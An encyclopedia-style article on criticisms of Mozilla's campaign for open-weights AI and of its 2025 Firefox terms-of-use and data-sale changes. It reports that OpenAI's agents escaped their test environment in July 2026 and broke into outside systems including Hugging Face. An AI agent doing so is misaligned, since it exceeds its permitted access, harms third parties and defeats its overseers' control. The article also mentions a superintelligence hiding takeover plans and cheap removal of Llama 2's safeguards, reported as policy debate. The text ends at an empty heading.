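# Criticisms of Mozilla's AI advocacy and of AI in Firefox

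## Mozilla and its case for open AI

Mozilla is a group of organisations that makes the Firefox web browser and campaigns for an open internet. The Mozilla Foundation, a US non-profit, runs the campaigns and owns the rest of the group, including the Mozilla Corporation, the taxable company that makes Firefox. Since 2023 Mozilla has campaigned for AI models that anyone can download, study and change. It has also built AI features into Firefox. Both the campaign and the features have drawn criticism.

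In its annual report, *State of Mozilla 2025*, Mozilla reported about 200 million monthly Firefox users, reserves of about $1.4 billion, and $658.5 million of Firefox-related income in 2024. The whole group expects to spend a similar amount, about $650 million, in 2026. It plans to put roughly a fifth of that, about $130 million, into trustworthy and open-source AI.

Mozilla depends heavily on money from Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Firefox. By August 2026, the US Justice Department was asking an appeals court to ban such payments, which the trial judge in its case against Google had refused to do (Belfiore, 2026, *La justice américaine pourrait enfoncer un clou de plus dans le cercueil*). Mozilla warned that without the money it might have to "exit the browser and browser engine markets" (MediaPost, 2026, *Tougher Google Antitrust Penalties Would Threaten Firefox,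 Mozilla Warns*). A browser engine is the software that turns a web page's code into what appears on the screen.

### Open models, closed models and the degrees between

Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model responds. The developer of an open-weights model publishes the weights so anyone can download, run and modify the model, though the training data and code may stay secret. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and offers the model only through a service, where the developer can monitor users or cut off their access.

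*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes several practical differences between open and closed models. More people can get an open model, and they can adapt it much more freely, including by training away its safeguards. They can also run it on their own machines, so a hospital or bank need not send confidential data to anyone. The developer usually cannot see what people do with the model and cannot recall the copies, so publishing the weights is irreversible.

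"Open" and "closed" are crude labels for AI systems. Mark Surman of Mozilla described a finer scale in August 2026, in Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI*. The framework grew out of a 2024 meeting of more than 40 researchers, developers and policy experts, convened by Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics, and the journal *Communications of the ACM* has now published it. It splits an AI system into parts (data, code, weights, documentation and others) and treats openness as a gradient across them. A developer might publish weights and keep the training data secret, or publish code and reveal little about how it tested the system. The most open systems are ones like the Swiss national model, which a public consortium trained on public supercomputers and released with its weights, data and training code.

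Surman further concluded from the framework that nobody can judge a model's safety from its weights alone, because the risk also depends on where the model runs, what safeguards and moderation surround it, and who governs it. He also concluded that there is no single correct level of openness, so developers and regulators have to weigh each case.

### The openness letter

Mozilla's best-known statement of its position, the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, is older than this framework. It appeared in October 2023 and gathered 1,821 signatures, from company executives as well as academics and campaigners. According to Columbia IGP's *Openness as Antidote*, Camille François of Columbia drafted it with Surman and Ayah Bdeir, then also at Mozilla, shortly before the UK's AI Safety Summit.

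Its signatories conceded at the start that open models carry risks, since malicious people can abuse them and ill-equipped developers can deploy them badly. But they argued that both things happen with proprietary technology too. If that is right, the possibility of misuse alone does not count against openness, and opponents have to show that open release makes matters worse.

The signatories also claimed that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. The letter is short and gives no mechanism in detail, but Kapoor and colleagues supply some. Much research on how models work inside, and on how to attack and protect them, requires the weights. Researchers cannot repeat an experiment on a closed model that its developer has since retired, and a closed model's filters can block some studies altogether. (Weights do not suffice for everything: tracing a bias to its origin takes the training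 data as well.)

A more recent incident also supports the claim. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own, left the environment in which OpenAI was testing them and broke into outside systems, including the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. According to Columbia IGP, Hugging Face could not determine the extent of the intrusion and contain it with closed models from US laboratories, and turned to a Chinese open-weights model for help. This is a single incident, but it shows defenders needing a model that another company could not restrict.

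The signatories also warned that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation can concentrate power in ways that hurt competition and innovation. Surman, Bdeir and colleagues (2024) developed this argument in *Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI*, drawing on Mozilla's own history. In the late 1990s Microsoft was close to monopolising web browsers, and Mozilla restored competition with an open-source browser. The paper describes the same pattern in AI. Leading companies stopped publishing their research and began selling access instead, large technology firms bought influence by investing in OpenAI and Anthropic, and some newer companies with such backing now urge limits on who may build or use the most powerful systems. On this view, a rule against open release would protect the firms that already lead.

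The signatories wanted regulators to have tools for monitoring large AI systems, alongside more independent research and lower barriers for new developers. They said they held "different views on how open source AI should be managed and released", but they jointly rejected the idea that tight proprietary control is the *only* protection against society-scale harm, calling it "naive at best, dangerous at worst". Someone could agree with that and still think a particular model too dangerous to publish. A few months later, Surman, Bdeir and colleagues wrote that open source alone would not solve all of AI's problems.

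### Marginal risk

If closed models are dangerous too, the quantity that matters is the difference. Kapoor and colleagues call it marginal risk: the extra danger to society from an open model, over and above what closed models and existing technology already make possible. Their 25 authors include one from Mozilla's AI company and two from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US digital rights group. They proposed six steps for assessing it, and worked through them for the use of AI to find flaws in software:

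1. **Threat.** Lone hackers, small groups or states use a model to search programs for flaws that they can exploit.
2. **Existing risk.** Attackers already have automated tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unexpected input until something breaks. An attacker needs one working flaw, while a defender has to deal with all of them.
3. **Existing defences.** Defenders can run the same tools first, layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose everything, and pay outsiders to report bugs.
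4. **Evidence of added risk.** The authors knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated the search with an open model. A closed model would not obviously be safer. Its developer can watch how people use it, but a request to find a flaw may come from an attacker or from someone trying to fix the program.
5. **Ease of defence.** Defenders can use language models too, and researchers had already used them to extend the reach of a popular fuzzer.
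6. **Assumptions.** Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and improving models do not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence.

The paper concluded that the models available in February 2024 posed a low marginal risk. That conclusion holds only as long as the assumptions in the last step remain true.

The same procedure can also produce evidence against open models. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to fake sexual images of real people and found a considerable marginal risk. People had been able to make such images with Photoshop for years, but open models made it easier. Anyone can adapt an open image model to depict a specific person, non-experts can then use the adapted model on a phone or laptop, and safeguards are easy to remove.

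The researchers checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They stressed that this did not make those studies wrong, but it meant the studies could not show on their own that open models had increased the danger. They also acknowledged that the framework offers no way to trade risks against benefits, covers only risks that someone has already thought of, and leaves out scenarios of AI takeover. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still fail to compare open models systematically with closed ones and existing tools.

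### The March 2024 letter to the Commerce Department

On 25 March 2024, Mozilla and CDT sent US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo a letter with nearly 50 signatories, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024), in response to her department's request for comments on models with widely available weights. They asked the department to base policy on clear evidence of marginal risk. For example, they argued that anyone who claims open models make disinformation campaigns easier to run should compare them with a closed image generator such as OpenAI's DALL-E 3, and with Photoshop. In a footnote they added that, according to earlier research, the cost of producing false material is not what limits such campaigns.

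Used in this way, marginal risk puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict open models, who have to show what the restriction would prevent. Mozilla (2024) summarized the research as showing only limited evidence that open models create risks that closed ones don't.

The signatories did allow that openness may make some risks worse. "We do not claim that openness is always beneficial," they wrote. For those cases they wanted narrow remedies, such as enforcing civil rights and unfair-trade law against specific harms. One source they quoted pointed to the screening of customers who buy biological sequences, which puts the check at the point where a would-be attacker needs materials. They argued against broad export controls on weights, on three grounds:

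- Controls could hold back American companies, as export controls on encryption in early web browsers had held back international e-commerce.
- Controls might not work in practice.
- Controls might be unconstitutional, since US courts have treated the source code of encryption software as protected speech.

They also asked for better measures of danger than the computing power that went into training a model.

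### Open models in 2026

The importance of these arguments depends partly on how good open models are. When they are far behind closed models, publishing one adds little danger and little competition. Mozilla now tracks the gap in its own report, which had its first edition in July 2026 and its second in September.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed models by about 4.4 months. The estimate uses data from METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. For closed models that length doubles about every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means the leading closed model handles tasks about 1.74 times as long (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5). For open models the length has been doubling faster, every 3.9 months, though Mozilla adds that the gap resets with every release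 cycle. Epoch AI, another research group, estimates an average lag of about four months using a broad index of benchmarks.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found something similar when it tested models on cyberattack skills. GLM-5.2, an open-weights model from June 2026, trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

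Open models look strongest on price. On 1 September 2026, the best open model scored three points below the leading closed model on a general index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, and it cost 60% as much.

"A case that hides its weak points is an advertisement," Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, wrote in introducing the report, and it lists a good many:

| Measure | Open models | Closed models |
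|---|---|---|
| Finding several facts in a text of a million tokens (word fragments) | 41% (DeepSeek V4-Pro) | 89% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Developers who use them | 79% | 71% |
| Developers who have them in production | 51% | 63% |

Closed models also keep a clear lead in expert professional work, where Anthropic's Fable 5 scores 92 Elo points higher than K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. That gap corresponds to winning about 63 of every 100 direct comparisons. Mozilla notes that many of the scores on which open models do well come from the companies that sell those models.

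The production figures come from a survey by the research firm SlashData for Mozilla. Developers cited the cost of computing (27%) and concerns about security, privacy or compliance (26%) as obstacles more often than weak performance (17%), and Mozilla concludes that open models lack the necessary tooling. At the report's launch, Mozilla also estimated that open models handle about a third of real-world AI use but earn only 4% of the revenue.

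Open models also come largely from China. In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models, had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. Few open-weight models are open in the fuller sense that Surman's framework describes. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that supplied the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, asks for in AI. Mozilla's report uses "open" to mean only that people can download the weights, unless it specifies otherwise.

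## Objections to Mozilla's AI advocacy

Some critics think Mozilla is wrong about the safety of publishing model weights. Such a mistake would do more damage now than in 2023, because the best open models are only a few months behind closed ones. Other critics object more to how often Mozilla's positions match those of large technology companies.

### The safety objection

The openness letter ends with the claim that "openness is an antidote, not a poison." The case against that claim has four premises:

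1. A developer who has published a model's weights cannot take them back.
2. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to drop its safeguards, for far less than it cost to build.
3. When researchers find a dangerous flaw in a published model, the copies already in circulation keep it.
4. At some point a model will be capable enough for a few malicious users to do catastrophic harm before defenders can prepare.

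If all four hold, publishing the weights of such a model makes a catastrophe more likely, however much researchers learn from it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, has made this argument since 2023. His issues from that November, published just after the openness letter, criticise open weights in general. *AI #37* (2023) criticises a different letter, about President Biden's executive order on AI. Its signatories included Marc Andreessen and others at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), and Yann LeCun of Meta, who had also signed Mozilla's letter. Both letters make the general claim that openness improves security, so much of the criticism also applies to Mozilla's.

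Few people dispute that publishing a model is irreversible or that retraining can remove its safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues, whose marginal-risk framework Mozilla relies on, accept both points. In *AI #36* (2023), Mowshowitz described a hackathon at MIT that put the cost of stripping the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 at about $200. The altered model would then help with recreating the 1918 influenza virus. A reader asked how $200 could undo work that must have cost Meta much more. Mowshowitz answered that safeguards can be removed crudely, but good ones have to be detailed enough to let legitimate requests through.

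He conceded that the relevant papers were already public and that an expert could have worked from them with more effort, but he claimed that the model lowers the expertise an attacker needs. Measuring that would require comparing people who use the model with people who have only ordinary tools, and Mowshowitz sketched such an experiment in *AI #37*. Teams with equal time and money would try to make a harmless compound about as hard to synthesise as a biological weapon, and a random subset of the teams would have an unrestricted model. He doubted that the result would change many minds. He also pointed out that if a model helps attackers today, later ones will help at least as much, whereas a failure to help today shows little about later models.

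#### Why software is a poor guide

Mozilla's confidence in public scrutiny comes from software, and the comparison with AI is weakest when it comes to repairs. When someone finds a security hole in Firefox, Mozilla fixes it and sends out an update. Users install the update because they are at risk. An AI developer can also publish a corrected model, but someone who wants to misuse the old one is in no danger from it and has good reason to keep it. Reviewers also cannot read a model's weights line by line, as they can source code. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #179 Part 2* (2026) that the usual safety arguments for open software "mostly don't apply to open weight models".

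Research on published weights can still improve the next model's safeguards, and honest users benefit from a corrected version. But releasing a correction does not change a copy that an attacker already has.

Mowshowitz suggests getting some of the same benefit by letting outside researchers examine a model's weights without publishing them. He admits that the weights might leak. The developer would also choose the researchers and could end their access, so this would be a weaker check on the developer than publication. Nor would it have given Hugging Face a model to defend itself with in July 2026.

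#### When does a model become too dangerous to publish?

The two sides disagree most about the premise concerning catastrophic capability. Mowshowitz acknowledges that open models become dangerous at a higher level of capability than he expected. In mid-2026 he thought open models would probably match the hacking ability of Mythos, a leading Anthropic model, within a year. The lag AISI measured in cyberattack skills makes that timing plausible.

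It is less clear how much harm would follow. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that the added cybersecurity risk is low, but this depends on defenders keeping their advantage. Mowshowitz sees two realistic outcomes, that defenders fix enough security holes in time or that everyone suffers the damage, and he expects a mixture. So the dispute is partly about how fast banks, hospitals and software companies can repair their systems, which neither Mozilla nor its critics control.

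### Krikorian's reply

*Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026) is Mozilla's most direct answer to the objection that published models cannot be recalled. It responds to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who told Congress in 2023 that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path" because nobody could monitor abuse of a published model or revoke access to it. Krikorian answered that revocation restrains only a lab's customers, because it depends on their contract with the lab, and the people Amodei fears "were never customers". Most of the labs that publish the strongest open-weight models, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, are also largely beyond the US government's reach.

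If only a closed model can do a job, attackers who want it done have to become customers and open an account, and the developer can then watch and intervene. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* (2023) gave an example. Research had shown that retraining could remove the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, but because the model was closed, OpenAI might still be able to monitor accounts for suspicious behaviour and block malicious use. Once an equally good open model exists, attackers don't need to become customers. So in his reply Krikorian assumes the open release that his opponents want to prevent.

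This argument is a much better reply to a ban that applies only in the United States, because strong Chinese weights are already on computers around the world and an American law would not remove them. Revocation achieves little for anything that open models can already do. For a new capability that only closed models have, it would gain some time, roughly four to seven months in cybersecurity at the recent pace. That could help a lot if defenders use the time.

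Revocation can also stop a lab's own model. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had permanently deactivated the model responsible. Nobody could have deactivated a model with thousands of private copies. Two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, have since introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large companies to be able to shut down a model or cut off its users. Mowshowitz notes that the bill covers only models that a company hosts, which excludes published weights.

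Krikorian adds that two million open models are already on Hugging Face and that many run on a laptop. That figure says little about catastrophic risk, because the models that worry critics are the few largest. Moonshot's latest Kimi model has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they fill about 1.4 terabytes, far more than a laptop's memory can hold. An attacker would need expensive hardware or would have to rent it, and a hosting company can cut off a tenant even though Moonshot cannot. (This is a weak check, since the attacker can go to another host.)

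His other argument is that the software around a model matters more than the model. One developer could build a scam-call operation and another a nurse-advice line on the same weights. The argument holds for ordinary products and is consistent with Surman's view that nobody can judge safety from weights alone. But a malicious user also writes the surrounding software, so safeguards there restrain only people who choose to keep them. Krikorian's complaint about revocation also applies here.

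### Where AI safety organizations stand

In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, from August 2026, Scott Alexander, a blogger who counts himself among AI safety advocates, reported that most organizations that worry about AI catastrophe had stayed quietly neutral on open weights. He knew of none that had made opposing open weights central to its activism, though he allowed that he might have missed one. A few have proposed policies that open weights could not survive, but they treat this as collateral damage.

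Alexander is neutral himself, even though he accepts that nobody can permanently align a model that anyone can retrain, and he doubts open weights will last. He would save political effort for dangers that give no warning. A superintelligent AI planning a takeover would hide its intentions, so waiting for evidence would be fatal. Criminal hacking would first cause visible damage, perhaps billions of dollars' worth, and governments would then react. He expects the same of bioterrorism. Attacks by non-state groups have usually killed nobody, and AI would make attackers slightly more effective before it made them vastly more effective. The counterargument he takes most seriously is that bioterrorist attacks are rare and AI is improving fast, so there might be no small attack as a warning.

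A ban after the first disaster would stop later releases but leave the model that caused the disaster in circulation, a problem Alexander doesn't address. Waiting is therefore riskier with open models than with closed ones. It works only if the first model to do serious harm is far less harmful than the worst anyone could build, and if defenders can adapt to it.

### Does Mozilla speak for the industry?

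The companies that share Mozilla's conclusions often have money at stake. Mozilla's list of signatories to the openness letter includes LeCun and Joelle Pineau of Meta, Anjney Midha of a16z, and three people from the French AI company Mistral, among them its chief executive, Arthur Mensch. Meta and Mistral were both publishing model weights at the time.

Still, those six are a small part of the first 82 signatories. More than a dozen came from universities. Others led or represented the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, two persistent critics of large technology companies, or the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Access Now, which campaign for digital rights. The March 2024 letter to the Commerce Department also had contributors from civil society and academia, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Letter to U.S. Commerce Secretary Raimondo urging protection of openness*.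 Most of these people have no obvious commercial motive in common with Meta.

#### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, a California bill that Senator Scott Wiener introduced in early 2024, tested Mozilla's general support for regulation. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to test these models and give "reasonable assurance" that neither the models nor their derivatives would cause or enable critical harms, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

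On 8 August 2024, Mozilla (2024) and two organizations that publish open models and tools, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, wrote to Wiener with four main requests:

- Define "reasonable assurance" more exactly.
- Reconsider the duty to certify outcomes, especially for derived models.
- Require the new state regulator, the Frontier Model Division, to update regularly the criteria for which models the law covers.
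- Broaden the definition of an open-source model to include releases with some legal or technical restrictions.

Mozilla welcomed the bill's plan for a public computing cluster. But it argued that open-model developers cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse their models, just as the maker of a word processor cannot guarantee that nobody will type a ransom note with it. A ransom note is a poor comparison for a bill about mass casualties, but a developer indeed cannot know what strangers will do with published weights. Mozilla saw this as a reason to relax the duty, while someone who accepts the safety objection would see it as a reason not to publish the weights.

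Later that month, legislators replaced "reasonable assurance" with a duty to take "reasonable care" and dropped the Frontier Model Division, which met part of Mozilla's complaint. The bill passed on 29 August, and Mozilla said the same day that it was "deeply concerned" that the bill would imperil openness and trustworthiness. A critical forum post, *Mozilla encourages Gavin Newsom to veto popular AI regulation bill* (2024), describes Mozilla as joining Google, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI in seeking a veto, against a coalition of labour unions, AI safety advocates and employees of AI companies. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, so its effect on open-source developers remains unknown. Mowshowitz maintains that it "would not have meaningfully restricted open models".

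SB 1047 also fits poorly with Mozilla's warning that badly designed AI rules will entrench the leading companies, because several of those companies fought the bill. They may simply have disliked the cost, and a rule that burdens leading companies can still help them if it burdens their rivals more. Even so, their opposition is some evidence that the bill was not designed to protect them.

#### The July 2026 letter

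By July 2026 the White House was considering restrictions on Chinese open models. On 24 July a group of companies published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which urged the government not to limit open weights too tightly. Krikorian put the number of signatories at 35, including Microsoft, Palantir and a16z. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 in early August, including Nvidia and Amazon, and wrote that Microsoft had shepherded the letter. The companies argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They also defended distillation, or training one model on another's outputs.

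Many of the signatories would profit from cheap open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Microsoft sells computing services. Mowshowitz describes the strategy as commoditizing a complement, meaning that a company gains when the things its customers need alongside its own product become cheaper. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) quotes Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, which also signed, as saying that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". But OpenAI and later Google, which sell closed models, signed too. Mowshowitz took this as a sign that companies give up nothing by signing. If so, little can be inferred from Mozilla's signature.

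Krikorian explained that Mozilla is "a very different company from many of the signatories" and does not always agree with them, but supports the letter's arguments, especially its claim that openness could be among the best routes to safe AI. Some of those arguments are disputed. Anthropic did not sign, and Amodei replied that the company had never sought a ban on open weights and wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also rejected the letter's suggestion that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers.

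Mozilla's side also argues from motive. Krikorian said the loudest safety arguments came around the time models became cheap, and that this was "not evidence of a conspiracy" but a matter of incentives. If that is a reason to be suspicious of Anthropic, Nvidia's chip sales are a reason to be suspicious of the July letter, but neither side's incentives determine whether its argument is correct.

#### The Mistral deal

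On 16 September 2026, Mozilla (2026) announced a partnership with Mistral. Mistral Small 4 would become an option in Smart Window, Firefox's optional AI assistant window, for users in the United States and Canada, and Smart Window would expand to France. Mozilla said it had chosen the model after evaluating its performance, including in several languages, and that users could still pick other models. The announcement includes no payment terms.

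The deal with Mistral is a direct commercial tie to a company whose chief executive signed the openness letter. Mistral gets access to Firefox users without building a browser, and Mozilla now has a product that depends partly on Mistral's success. Mozilla had already been campaigning for open AI for almost three years, so the deal cannot explain why the campaign began, but it could make Mozilla slower to criticise Mistral or to support a rule that would hurt the company.

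### Should open-source AI get special treatment?

David Atkinson, a legal scholar and former in-house lawyer at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes open models, criticises the exemptions that open-source developers seek. In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (2025), he argues that open generative AI should meet the same legal and ethical standards as closed systems, and that giving away the result does not excuse a developer for infringing copyright or violating privacy. He would allow a safe harbour only for genuine non-commercial research that meets strict conditions.

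Atkinson sees little evidence that open models break up the AI oligopoly or benefit society more than closed ones do. He also thinks developers have selfish reasons to call themselves open, including a better reputation and lighter regulation. His main examples are the Allen Institute, Hugging Face and Meta, not Mozilla. However, he classes Mistral as "mostly closed", while Mozilla's announcement of its partnership with Mistral presents both as open-source advocates.

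His criticism applies where Mozilla has supported separate treatment. The Mozilla Foundation's *Openness & AI* welcomed dedicated language on open source in drafts of the EU's AI Act, because open development brings innovation and lets researchers examine models. In the SB 1047 letter, Mozilla asked for responsibilities in proportion to "technical feasibility and end user impact". A developer who publishes a model's weights can no longer feasibly control their use, so under this standard the decision to publish could excuse the developer from duties that a closed competitor has to meet. Mowshowitz had the same worry in 2023, when he accused open-source advocates of seeking "special exceptions to the rules any sane civilization would impose".

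Mozilla could answer that different products need different rules, and that a duty nobody can fulfil amounts to a ban. That is a fair answer for a model with low marginal risk, but a ban may be right for a model that could help someone cause mass casualties.

### What would show influence

The Mozilla Foundation's *Sign the Petition* calls for enforceable regulation and rejects self-regulation. Surman (2023) addressed privacy protection and legal liability for AI in his submission to the Senate's *AI Insight Forum*. A typical industry lobby would not make these demands, but they are general enough for a company to accept easily.

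Mozilla's agreement with industry does not by itself show whether industry has shaped its views. Mozilla and Nvidia could both favour open weights, Mozilla because it believes in user control and Nvidia because it wants to sell chips. Mozilla's income from Google does not explain much here either, because although both opposed SB 1047, Google also sells closed models that compete with the open ones Mozilla promotes.

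Better evidence of influence would be a change of position that followed a payment, company lobbyists drafting Mozilla's submissions, or a contract that limited what Mozilla could say about a partner. None of this has come to light. Mozilla could provide evidence of its independence by backing a specific rule that its allies oppose, such as one requiring companies including Mistral to disclose their training data, or one requiring open models to pass safety tests before release.

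## The 2025 Firefox Terms of Use

In February 2025 many Firefox users accused Mozilla of violating its manifesto, which calls privacy fundamental and promises people a say in how their data is used. Mozilla had published terms of use that gave it a licence over whatever people typed into the browser, and it had deleted a promise never to sell their data. It withdrew the licence within four months and had restored the promise by January 2026.

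### The licence

Mozilla announced the terms on Wednesday, 26 February 2025, in *Introducing a terms of use and updated privacy notice for Firefox*. Forrester's *Firefox Goes Off Brand* gives the date as 25 February. 5i13ghzt462u noted in *Firefox ToS*, a complaint in Mozilla's bug tracker, that the terms document was dated 25 February.

Mozilla called these Firefox's first terms of use, but Firefox 3.0 had come with a Mozilla licence agreement that people accepted by clicking a button or installing the program. More recently, Mozilla had relied on its open-source licence and a short notice inside the browser. People were upset in 2025 because the new terms included a licence over their own input.

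A content licence is permission to use material that belongs to someone else. Mozilla's was nonexclusive, so users could still license the same material to others, and royalty-free, so Mozilla paid nothing. Online services often ask for such licences because they copy users' material onto their own servers, which could otherwise infringe copyright. A browser has less need of one because when someone posts a comment on a website, the browser sends the text to the site and Mozilla gets no copy. But a few features do send material to Mozilla, and a cautious lawyer might want a licence to cover them. For example, the mobile version of Firefox can summarise a web page, and on some phones it sends the page to a Mozilla server to do so.

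As complaints came in, Mozilla added a note to its announcement. It said that it needed the licence for basic functions, since without it "we couldn't use information typed into Firefox". It also said that the licence gave it no ownership of users' data. Two days after the announcement, Mozilla's *An update on our terms of use* (2025) replaced the clause. By June the licence was gone altogether:

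| | First version, from Mozilla (2025) | Revision of 28 February | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | "all rights necessary to operate Firefox" | "the rights necessary to operate Firefox" | Unchanged from the revision |
| Acting for the user | "acting on your behalf to help you navigate the internet" | Deleted | Deleted |
| Material under licence | Information that users "upload or input" | "the content you input in Firefox" | No licence |
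| Purpose of the licence | To help users "navigate, experience, and interact with online content", as their use of Firefox indicates | "doing as you request" with the content | No licence |
| Ownership | No mention | Mozilla gets none | No mention |

The most important difference between the first two versions is the purpose for which Mozilla may use what a user enters. If someone writes a webmail message about a holiday, both versions cover sending it, because the user requested that. Under the first version, Mozilla might also have argued that using the message to pick travel stories for the user's start page would help that person "experience" online content. Under the second, it would have to show that the user had asked for the stories.

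The words on ownership had little effect, because a nonexclusive licence does not transfer ownership. AdGuard's *Mozilla deletes promise to 'never sell' your data* argued that the revision was even vaguer than the original because it sent users to the Privacy Notice for details. But the first version had also referred to that notice.

A later comment on the bug report pointed to terms dated 10 June 2025, which no longer contained the licence. Mozilla's *Firefox Terms of Use FAQ* says the company reconsidered and decided that the Privacy Notice covered the permissions it needed. Mozilla still has a general permission to do what running Firefox requires, but it had told users in February that basic functions depended on the licence, and Firefox has worked without it since June.

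### The promise not to sell data

Until February 2025, a Firefox FAQ answered the question of whether Firefox sells personal data with "Nope. Never have, never will." Neowin's *Mozilla shifts its stance on user data protection* cites a copy archived on 30 January. Mozilla deleted that answer and qualified the denial in its general privacy FAQ to say that it did not sell data "in the way that most people think about 'selling data'".

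Mozilla explained that some laws define a sale more broadly than most people do, and gave the California Consumer Privacy Act as an example. Under that law, a business sells personal information if it discloses it or makes it available to another business for "monetary or other valuable consideration". IAPP's *What does valuable consideration mean under the CCPA* notes that the law does not define "valuable consideration". According to LexBlog, some other states count only exchanges for money as sales.

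A company that denied selling data did run a legal risk. In 2022 California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a settlement with the cosmetics retailer Sephora, which had told customers that it did not sell personal information. Sephora had let advertising and analytics companies collect data about its customers in return for free or discounted services. Inside Privacy's *California Attorney General Announces First CCPA Settlement* reports that the attorney general's complaint called these exchanges sales. Sephora replied that the law does not use "sale" in its traditional sense, according to Courthouse News, and Mozilla made much the same point three years later.

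#### A worked example

Suppose a browser maker shows advertisements on its start page. Each time someone clicks on one, it sends the advertising company a record with a device identifier, the user's city and the time. The advertising company pays no money for the records, but it gives the browser maker free use of an analytics service that normally costs $50,000 a year. Under California's definition:

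1. The records are personal information, because the identifier links each one to a particular device and so to its owner.
2. The browser maker discloses them to another business.
3. The free service is valuable consideration, on the attorney general's reading.
4. The transfer would escape the definition if a contract held the advertising company to the law's strict standards for service providers, as Alston & Bird's *Sephora Ordered to Make Up for CCPA Violations* explains. In this example there is no such contract.

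Under California's definition, then, the browser maker has sold data. In ordinary speech, it is less clear whether this is a sale. Someone who thinks a sale requires payment in money would say it isn't, while someone else would say the browser maker bartered the records for a $50,000 service. Several Firefox users took the second view. One wrote that California's definition was "exactly and explicitly" what they did not want Mozilla to do.

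If the browser maker sends only totals, such as 12,000 people in Chicago who saw the advertisement and 240 who clicked on it, nobody can link those numbers to a person. They therefore fit the description of aggregate information in a bill amending the law (California Legislature, 2019), and sharing them is not a sale of personal information. Individual records with the identifiers removed are harder to classify. The bill excludes them from aggregate information, and their status depends largely on whether someone could trace them back to a person.

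Mozilla said it strips identifying details from the data it shares with partners, shares only aggregates, or uses technology that hides who the data came from. If it shared only aggregates, California's definition of a sale would have given it little reason to drop its promise not to sell personal data. Either some of its sharing came closer to meeting that definition, or its lawyers were being careful.

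#### Why in 2025?

The timing is the weakest part of Mozilla's explanation. California's definition was several years old by 2025, and Mozilla had kept its promise through the Sephora case. In a 2024 disclosure required by some regions' data laws, Mozilla still said that it "does not sell personal data".

Mozilla's advertising business, however, had grown. AdGuard cites Mozilla's 2024 purchase of Anonym, a company that measures how well advertisements work, and an ad-measurement feature that Mozilla turned on by default in Firefox. AdGuard sells ad blockers, so it has an interest in this argument. Still, its account is compatible with Mozilla's, because a company that shares more data with advertisers has more reason to worry about how the law defines a sale. Mozilla said it shared data to make Firefox "commercially viable", and it had good reason to want income that did not come from Google.

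### What users objected to

On Mozilla's forum, AshleyT's *An Update on our Terms of Use*, a Mozilla employee's post about the revision, drew 146 replies, most of them angry. The best of the critics didn't assume bad faith. One had used Firefox for around 20 years and wanted to know why a browser suddenly needed permission for what it had always done. Another pointed out that Apple's Safari had no such licence. A commenter on LWN's *Terms of use and privacy changes for Firefox* (2025), an article on a news site for Linux developers, quoted a comparison with a hammer, whose manufacturer does not hammer nails on the owner's behalf. Mozilla's later removal of the licence supports these critics. (The hammer is a good comparison for loading web pages and a poor one for features that run on Mozilla's servers.)

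Others objected to the drafting. An illustrator who licenses drawings to clients said these contracts normally state the purpose, the region, the period and whether the client can pass the rights on. Mozilla's licence had no end date and no terms on transferring the rights. The illustrator argued that Mozilla could therefore hand someone's unreleased computer game to another company to publish. That doesn't follow, because an author who moves game files through Firefox isn't asking for the game to be published.

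Mozilla probably lost more trust by deleting the promise than through the licence. It had used the promise to attract users, writing in its *Firefox data privacy promise* that "we will never sell what little personal info we have". One government IT worker said their office had chosen Firefox for its privacy and would now stop using it. Such users could easily understand a short, unconditional promise and hold Mozilla to it, which is hard to do with a long privacy notice with many exceptions. A more moderate commenter asked Mozilla to replace the old answer with an accurate one if it was no longer true. That would have been easy for Mozilla and more open than deleting the answer.

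#### Did the terms allow AI training?

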